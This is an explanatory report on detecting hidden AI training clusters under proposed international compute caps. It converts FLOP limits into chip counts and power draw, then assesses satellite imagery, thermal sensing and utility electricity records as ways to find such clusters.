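# Detecting undeclared AI training clusters under a global compute cap

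## What is being looked for, and how large is it?

Detecting undeclared AI training clusters means finding large groups of AI chips whose owners have hidden them from the people enforcing an agreement to limit AI training. No such agreement exists yet, but researchers have proposed several, usually built around a compute cap. A compute cap forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation, or allows larger training runs only if the developer declares them and accepts monitoring.

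A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers start with random weights and feed the model enormous quantities of text or other data over weeks or months, repeatedly measuring the error in its predictions and using software to adjust the weights to reduce it. This whole process is called a training run. Using the finished model, for instance to answer questions, is called inference, and the same chips can do both jobs.

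Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the unit for a chip's speed. FLOP measures the total amount of computation and FLOP/s measures how fast a chip does it, so slow chips can still complete a large training run if they have enough time.

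An AI chip is a processor built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Since chips differ in speed, analysts express quantities in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. A cluster is a group of AI chips connected so that they can work on one model. A data center is a place that houses computers. Epoch AI, a research organization that maps the largest sites, counts several buildings as one AI data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), whether or not a network connects them. A data center can therefore hold several clusters, and a small cluster can sit in a building that doesn't look like a data center. Searchers are looking for clusters, but from outside they can usually see only the building.

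### What a cap forbids, and why hidden chips matter

A strict cap bans all training runs above the limit. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on arms control and AI, takes a milder rule as its reference case, a US–China agreement that prohibits runs above a threshold unless the party declares them in advance and lets the other side monitor them. A hidden cluster is the obvious way to evade either rule.

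As of early December 2026, no global cap is in force. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that neither government had given details of their content or timing. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the two leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but they did not put this in a written statement. Trump has said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Leading American companies have signed a voluntary White House accord. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover board committees, external auditors and internal controls, but do not mention a limit on computation.

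Pressure for something stronger grew during the year. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to halt development temporarily, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

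Any such limit is worth about as much as the chance that somebody would notice a violation. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes this point about nearly every scheme for slowing AI development by restricting its inputs, including schemes that never mention computation, because developers can evade them by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). These limits would have the same weakness, since nobody can measure the perplexity of a model they don't know about.

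Even parties that comply with the cap need detection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips, which could bring down an agreement that both were keeping. Arms control offers a partial precedent. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which War on the Rocks points out were exactly the tests that required intrusive verification.

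Searchers also have to find a cluster before its training run ends. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop dangerous systems before anyone has trained them, because afterwards governments would also have to control inference, which takes more invasive measures. If searchers find the cluster a month after the run ends, the model already exists and its owner may have copied it elsewhere.

### Hidden clusters, declared clusters and new chips

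Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a cap into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that known clusters do nothing forbidden. Authorities must track new chips from the factory to a monitored facility so that none are diverted. Finally, someone must find existing chips that their owners never declared. This report covers only the third task, the search for undeclared clusters.

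The separation matters because good work on the other tasks can be mistaken for an answer to this one. Lifland, for example, wants AI companies to report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors verifying the reports. Even if auditors did this flawlessly at every declared site, they would learn very little about an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise treat locating chips and checking their use as separate goals. To locate chips, they prefer tracking them and their supply chain to relying on spotting secret data centers, partly because they think such data centers may be hard to detect.

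Tracking new chips successfully would make the search much easier. If no new chips could leak, a hidden cluster could use only chips that existed when the agreement began, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search would be needed only at the start. If the supply chain leaked, the search would have to continue indefinitely.

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as caps get lower. Inspectors can watch a known chip in a small facility much as they would in a large one, and very few manufacturers handle the most advanced chips. A small hidden site, by contrast, leaves weaker traces and is easier to confuse with ordinary buildings. If the search fails, inspectors can monitor only the chips that owners choose to show them. Yet when Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals, they found that the proposals focus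 on controlling known facilities and give less attention to the other two tasks. They don't conclude that research should shift entirely to detection, since progress there may be harder.

### The proposed limits

The size of the smallest cluster a searcher has to find depends on the cap. Four of the eight proposals deal with verification methods and don't specify a limit. The other four, all from 2025, do. They are by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence; Al Ramiah and colleagues; Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre. The table lists the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten collected them. The H100 counts in brackets were calculated for this report, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

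| Proposal | Training runs forbidden above | Runs needing approval or a license above | Clusters forbidden above | Clusters needing monitoring or a license above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no separate limit | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
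| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The MIRI rule on clusters is stricter than a duty to register, because Scher and colleagues would prohibit any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply well beyond the big AI companies. Scher and colleagues also set a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on post-training (further training of an existing model).

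The strict limits on training runs differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they chose a low limit because they think one set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. Their cap is low even by 2025 standards. It would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they put at about 5 × 10²⁴. A cap may also have to come down over time, since by their estimate the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year.

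### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

Searchers can't see FLOP, so they have to convert a cap into a number of chips and a supply of electricity to know what to look for. The conversion below is this report's own, not taken from any of the proposals.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. In a real run, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes 40% utilization, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time takes about 290 chips. Assuming 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the power for servers, network and cooling, 290 chips draw about 400 kW, or 0.4 megawatts (MW).

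In general:

number of chips = size of the run in FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × length of the run in seconds)

The next table applies this to four sizes of run. The cost column covers only the chips, at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, which comes to about $31,000 per H100.

| Size of run | Chips, 100-day run | Power | Cost of those chips | Chips, one-year run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
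| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | $9 million | 79 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | $90 million | 790 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | $900 million | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | $9 billion | 79,000 | 110 MW |

The right-hand columns show that a year-long run needs a little over a quarter of the chips and power of a run lasting a little over three months. Completing 10²⁴ FLOP within 30 days takes about 960 chips and 1.4 MW. A longer run draws less power but uses the same total energy, roughly 970 megawatt-hours for 10²⁴ FLOP. A year-long run also gives searchers a year to find the cluster while it is running, instead of a little over three months.

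These figures are accurate to within a factor of two or three, and they probably overstate what a hider would need. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers behind the 10¹⁵ figure, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilization in their cost estimates. On those assumptions, 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days takes about 116 H100s. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt, which lowers the figures in the power column further. But a less skilled team with poor utilization would need more chips and power. Sources also differ on the power each chip needs. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, so they equate 10 MW with 10,000 chips, whereas 1.4 kW gives about 7,100.

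The right row to look at depends on a proposal's cluster limit as well as its strict FLOP limit. Miotti and colleagues would forbid runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and any cluster faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is about 10,000 H100s and 14 MW. The run limit alone suggests a search for 400 MW clusters, but a violator would hit the cluster limit first, because a cluster at that limit would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The licensing duty starts at a hundredth of the cluster limit. Aguirre's cluster limit is ten times higher, at about 140 MW, and a cluster of that size could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days.

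The MIRI proposal has a similar gap between the smallest cluster that breaks the rule and the smallest that could do what the rule is meant to prevent. A group of exactly 16 H100s draws about 22 kW and would need five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. It could reach the lower limit for post-training in six months, which is a real weakness in the proposal. For full training runs, though, a searcher could miss many hidden groups of 20 or 30 chips without much harm, as long as nobody could make them work together and the searcher still found clusters of several hundred chips.

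### The largest known sites

Companies build their biggest sites openly, and these sites are far larger than most of the clusters in the table. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of power for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. A site with New Carlisle's power supply could run about 740,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under six weeks.

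Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 it had reached 300,000, about what the last row of the table requires for a 100-day run, and it is now well above that. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

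None of this shows that anyone is hiding a large cluster today. Scher and colleagues judged in late 2025 that governments were probably not yet running large secret AI facilities, but that this could change as governments recognized the stakes.

The smallest cluster in the range, for a 100-day run at the MIRI limit, would fit in roughly three 12-meter containers, since Koopmanschap and Barten note that one can hold 100 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle has about 2,500 times the power that such a run needs. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect clusters down to about 10 MW. The 100-day runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP fall below that threshold, and a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP is almost exactly at it.

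## What can satellites see of a data center?

Satellites can photograph only the outside of a data center, so an analyst searching for AI chips looks for the equipment that powers and cools them, much of which has to stand outdoors. This equipment is easy to recognize at a large site, but at a small one it looks like the air conditioning of an ordinary building. The 10 MW limit mentioned above is an estimate of the size at which it becomes recognizable.

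### From cleared land to running fans

How much an analyst can see depends mostly on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 meters, enough to see a new clearing or a large roof. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell much sharper images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst, the equipment around a large data center is visible at 50 centimeters or better. The small fans on some cooling units are visible only at resolutions better than 30 centimeters.

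Builders clear the land first, and free satellite images are good enough to show it. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov measured this clearing with Sentinel-2 images. Plants reflect a lot of near-infrared light and absorb red light, so the vegetation index (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red) falls when builders strip the ground. Janosov detected a break in the index from construction at nineteen sites and a substantial loss of vegetation at fourteen, with a median fall of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. But builders also clear land for warehouses and housing, and a data center in a desert or an old factory may show no vegetation loss.

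Before a data hall's roof goes on, analysts can sometimes see from the foundations how the builders plan to arrange the server racks. The finished hall is usually the largest building in its area and has a flat, pale roof. Many warehouses fit this description too, but they have trucks and loading bays along their edges.

The Federation of American Scientists followed this sequence at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna is building a 100 MW site. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14, 2024, one day before Khazna announced the project, shows disturbed ground. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Cheap or free images were enough to show that Khazna had overstated its progress, although the site's location was already known.

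Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three kinds of equipment that together distinguish a finished AI data center from a warehouse or factory: a substation, backup generators and cooling units. The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables, but in China it is often inside a building with only the cables showing. Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain rectangular boxes in a row beside the hall. They have no fans on top, so analysts can tell them from cooling units.

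Some sites also get their main power supply from gas turbines, whose exhaust stacks look like circles from above. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the permits covered 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Overhead photographs can therefore reveal equipment that an owner hasn't declared, but only if someone decides to photograph the site.

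Cooling is the most useful of the three signs. Modern AI halls produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or the surrounding ground. Some sites use cooling towers, which evaporate water and look like large blocks with a few wide fans. Others use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with many small fans. Each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 24 fans. The amount of cooling can also distinguish AI halls from ordinary ones on the same campus. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, only two of the three zones have the cooling capacity that AI requires, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

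The Horinger site also shows how analysts judge whether a building is running. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and Epoch AI counted Building 1 as operational 20 months later, on June 11, 2025. The building was structurally complete, and some of its fans showed colored streaks. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above some of Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4's towers had no vapor, and a crane still stood over the building. By May, Building 4's fans showed the same streaks and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted it as running.

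With twenty months of warning, inspectors who notice the land clearing can visit long before a training run starts. The warning may be shorter, since xAI planned to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in only 12 months. There is no land clearing to notice if the owner moves chips into an existing building, which is a realistic option for a small cluster.

### Estimating power from the fans

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team often has little direct information about a site's power, and that cooling is a good way to estimate it. Analysts first identify the type of cooling unit. They then count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space each unit takes up. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements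 into the amount of heat each unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

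At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, an analyst can count seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute per cooling tower ton, and one ton is 4,396 W. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the estimate from the photograph. The cooling overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE, so the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW for the whole site.

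Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW. The cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the heat a unit removes depends on how its owner runs it. The version that 404 Media quoted attributed this to fan speed, which a photograph can't show. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. It knew the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. In cases where it had only another estimate for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of that estimate.

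These checks probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, since Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data. They also concern sites whose owners had no reason to mislead anyone. The largest error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building. They recognized that figure as impossible for the building's size, but they might not have noticed a smaller error.

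The method fails completely for some designs. Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Even at half a kilowatt per chip, 20,000 of them would draw 10 MW. Large clusters can therefore lack visible cooling even when the owner, like Amazon, isn't trying to hide anything. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips use more power in less space.

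Documents help correct such mistakes. Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often states how many there are and how powerful each is. Owners often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the total gives a second estimate of the site's power capacity, though the largest AI sites increasingly install less. Some applications also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI's six sources put the facility power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The owner of an undeclared cluster would presumably skip the permit or falsify the application, so searchers would have to rely on less accurate estimates from satellite images.

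Even an inspector who knew a data center's exact power capacity couldn't tell how many chips it holds or what kind they are. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised this objection to satellite monitoring in late 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists accepts that photographs can't show the chips. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the owner and the date the building opened. Computing speed per megawatt varies widely with chip type. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. Google Omaha has about 840 per megawatt. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now lists as the largest site, has 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. An inspector who knew only the power could therefore misjudge the computing speed by a factor of about 2.5, in addition to any error in the power estimate.

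### Finding a site without a tip

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media, then uses satellite images to find its exact location and follow its construction. For example, the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, and further reading narrowed some of them down to Madison County. Analysts searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

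The Ohio discoveries come closest to a search for undeclared clusters. They suggest that a person who knows what to look for can find large sites by scanning a limited area. Searching a whole country is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because the buildings may be too generic to recognize. It puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, photographing a country the size of China (9.6 million square kilometers) once would cost about $144 million, not including the cost of examining the images. A government with its own reconnaissance satellites would not pay these prices, but it would still have to choose which areas to photograph.

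Geography doesn't narrow the search much either. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a site's distance from its users matters little, because a model takes far longer to process a request than the data takes to travel. A cluster used only for training has even less reason to be near a city. But it does need power, so searchers could start where a large supply is available.

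The share of the world's AI chips that Epoch AI has mapped roughly indicates how much open sources can reveal. At launch, its database covered 13 large American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). These sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered to customers worldwide over the previous several years. Epoch AI gives this as about 15%, which is a share of delivered AI computing capacity, not of data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as 15% of 20.2 million chips, apparently combining the percentage with the total from another Epoch AI dataset.

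Coverage has grown quickly since then. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 44% of global AI computing capacity, at 86 sites. By November 6 the estimate was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. The database now has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch, a nonprofit, works mostly from public documents and commercial images.

The 45% figure, though, doesn't measure the chance of finding a hidden cluster. Epoch AI mostly chooses sites by size, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and has only recently begun to expand outside the United States. Much of the missing 55% is probably in places it hasn't studied yet, and the wide interval reflects how uncertain the totals are. Owners or local press had also already publicly discussed most of the sites it has mapped, so a hidden cluster would be harder to find than an average site on the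 map.

At the 10 MW limit, an analyst who is already looking at the right building can probably recognize it as a data center. Finding that building without a lead is harder, and Epoch AI's coverage seems incomplete even for data centers much larger than that. Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

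### Why small sites look ordinary

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the 10 MW limit to the kind of cooling equipment each size of cluster needs. The table summarizes their comparison.

| Size of cluster | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Rows of cooling towers, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², and on 3% of smaller ones |
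| 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, which contain 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | Two to six cooling units with condensers outside | Similar packaged units on 43% of buildings, which contain 58% of floor space |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are only economic above 5 to 10 MW, so few buildings that small have any, and a row of them would give an analyst good reason to be suspicious. A cluster a tenth of the size needs the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and ordinary air-conditioning units are enough for one a hundredth of the size.

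The number of chillers also grows with the cluster's power. Koopmanschap and Barten say an air-cooled chiller typically has a capacity of a few hundred tons. A ton of refrigeration is about 3.5 kW, so a 300-ton chiller removes about 1 MW of heat. A 1 MW cluster needs one or two chillers, too few to stand out. A 10 MW cluster needs about ten, and a 100 MW cluster about a hundred, arranged in rows that few other buildings have. Sharper images would help an analyst count the chillers, but not distinguish a single chiller on a data center from one on a hospital.

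A careful owner could also make a 10 MW data center harder to identify by putting it in a larger building. A lot of cooling is suspicious on a small building, but 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters have cooling towers. An analyst could still notice that there were too many towers for an office or mall of that size, but would have to measure them rather than just spot them.

The only empirical test behind the 10 MW figure comes from a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that classifies images as data centers or other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had power capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

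It's hard to tell from this sample how small a site the classifier can detect. It missed all four sites below 10 MW, but the largest of these was 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, or somewhat higher. The misses could also be due to chance, since a classifier that recognized half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites were in the sample. With ten sites, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and with 30 it could be about 10%. They also don't report a false alarm rate. The score means little without one, because a program that labeled every building a data center would also score perfectly.

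Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis, which they argue is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW but not that it is impossible below that. They also note that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research. The Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic about automation. It describes automated detection of data centers as still mostly conceptual, because it would need a great many training images and because other industrial sites look so similar. The equipment comparison seems to be better evidence than the classifier, because it gives a reason why small sites are hard to recognize that doesn't depend on one program or one sample.

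If satellites can detect data centers down to roughly 10 MW, they are useful for enforcing the looser caps and nearly useless for the strictest. Aguirre's limit on clusters (about 140 MW) is well above that threshold, and Miotti and colleagues' limit (about 14 MW) is only slightly above it. A cluster for a 100-day run at the MIRI limit would need only one modest chiller or a handful of air-conditioning units.

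### What heat adds

Almost all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. Khazna plans a 100 MW data center on 100,000 square meters in Ajman, or 1,000 W per square meter, about as much as strong midday sunlight delivers. That heat might make such a site easy to spot with a thermal camera, which records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off.

Comparing a data center's heat with sunlight is somewhat misleading, because most of that heat never warms the roof. Air-cooled chillers blow it into the air, which is largely transparent to thermal cameras, and cooling towers remove much of it by evaporating water. Thermal images mainly show the warm surfaces of the cooling equipment, the substation and perhaps the building itself. Night images are probably more useful, because during the day the sun also heats every other roof in the area.

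Resolution matters even more for thermal images than for photographs. The thermal cameras on the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 meters wide, so each pixel gives one average temperature for a hectare. The Ajman site would cover about ten pixels, enough to show a warm patch but not which equipment caused it. A 10 MW cluster in a 2,000-square-meter hall would fill only a fifth of a pixel, so its heat would blend with that of any parking lots and roofs in the rest of the pixel.

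The British company SatVu offers much finer detail. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched on March 30, 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, at which the same small hall would cover about 160 pixels. SatVu has published a 3.5-meter thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The halls, the rows of cooling equipment and the substation fall in separate pixels, so an analyst can compare their temperatures. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signs of data centers to be visible at this resolution, but it leaves the testing to future research. An image of one large, well-known site doesn't show how well the method would work in a search.

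Thermal images could mainly help show whether a site is running, and perhaps which parts of it. Fan streaks and vapor in photographs give some idea of this, but they don't appear in every image or with every type of cooling. A thermal image could show that a supposedly empty warehouse stays warm through a winter night, or that a data center is still operating after its owner claims to have shut it down. It might also help estimate how much of the equipment's capacity is in use, which counting fans doesn't measure. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

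Thermal images don't show what a data center's computers are doing. A bitcoin mine is a good stand-in for an AI cluster in these images because both pack many heavily used computers into a small space, but this similarity also means that analysts can't distinguish the two by heat alone. They also can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a company using an existing model to answer customers' questions. Thermal images show only heat that reaches the surface near the building, so an owner could hide this heat by releasing it underwater or underground.

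Aircraft and drones can carry sharper thermal cameras than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone images to determine when a site starts running. But unlike satellites, aircraft and drones need permission to enter a country's airspace, and the government most likely to hide a large cluster could refuse it.

### Clouds, gaps between images, and radar

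Cloud and smoke block ordinary photographs, and cloud also blocks thermal images. How much this matters depends on what the searcher wants to see. Two Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most places about every five days, or about six times in 30 days. If cloud hides a site on half the passes, and each pass is independent, the chance of getting no clear image in 30 days is under 2%. If cloud hides the site on nine passes out of ten, the chance is 53%. Cloudy weather tends to last several days, so the real chance of getting no clear image is higher.

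Gaps between clear images are only a minor problem for detecting construction, since a project that takes 20 months will almost certainly appear in at least one. Evidence of operation is easier to miss. The cooling fans are visible only in sharp images, and somebody usually has to order and pay for each one. Epoch AI's page on Horinger lists only seven high-resolution images of the site. Building 4 did not seem to be running at full capacity on March 5, 2026, and was counted as operational on May 12, which leaves a gap of 68 days in its published history. A month-long training run could begin and end within a gap like that. Searchers covering an entire country would have longer gaps at most sites, except those they already had a reason to watch closely.

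Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they send out microwaves and record the echoes. They are good at detecting new buildings and disturbed ground, but they don't measure temperature, and small details such as fans are harder to interpret in a radar image than in a photograph. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the methods that researchers have yet to assess for tracking data centers. Radar may be most useful for spotting construction in cloudy regions, so that analysts know where to order a sharp photograph on the next clear day.

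## Does electricity use give a training cluster away?

A cluster that looks ordinary from above still uses far more electricity than an ordinary building. A 10 MW cluster in a 2,000-square-meter hall uses 5,000 watts per square meter, while the average American commercial building uses about 15. Anyone who could compare each building's electricity use with its size would notice the difference. But many legitimate customers also use this much power, and the owner of a hidden cluster has some choice about where the power comes from and who sees the records.

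### What a utility knows about its customers

A utility typically reads a large customer's meter every 15 minutes or every hour, which shows how much power the customer uses over the course of the day. Offices, shops and schools use much less at night, but a training cluster runs around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten take the resulting high, flat load as the pattern to look for in utility records.

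The utility also has the paperwork for the connection. A new customer who wants tens of megawatts has to apply for them, and the utility has to check that its lines and transformers can carry the load. Grid operators have recently begun asking large computing sites for more information, because these sites can disturb the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) explains that owners must now submit a computer model of how their site will react to a disturbance. Australia's new rule, which covers loads above 30 MW that connect through power electronics, took effect on November 12, 2026.

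Someone who wanted 50 MW for a hidden cluster would therefore have to lie in a technical document, and the lie could well go unnoticed. In the procedures Cheerla examined, no step compares the submitted model with the site's measured behavior, although operators require this comparison for generators. An owner could also avoid a new application by taking over a closed factory with its old connection. The meter would then show that electricity use stopped and later resumed at a steadier level, which a utility could find if asked to look.

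### How many other customers look similar

The best-known count of data centers is a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Koopmanschap and Barten report it as 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW (70% confidence interval) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The count above 10 MW was probably too low even then, because it missed Chinese sites and data centers that companies run for themselves. After three years of rapid construction, it must now be even further below the true number.

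Inspectors could plausibly visit every data center above 10 MW, even if there are now several thousand. But it would be hard to tell data centers from other customers that run day and night, such as smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, both in electricity use and in thermal images. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Many mines shut down when electricity prices spike, while the owner of expensive AI chips would normally keep them running, so a supposed mine that keeps running through price spikes might be worth inspecting.

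At 1 MW, customers with similar electricity use include hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten say the United States has millions of comparable commercial customers at 100 kW. That can't be right if each uses 100 kW continuously, because two million of them would use 200 GW, and all American commercial customers together average about 160 GW. The true number is probably in the hundreds of thousands at most, which is still far too many to inspect.

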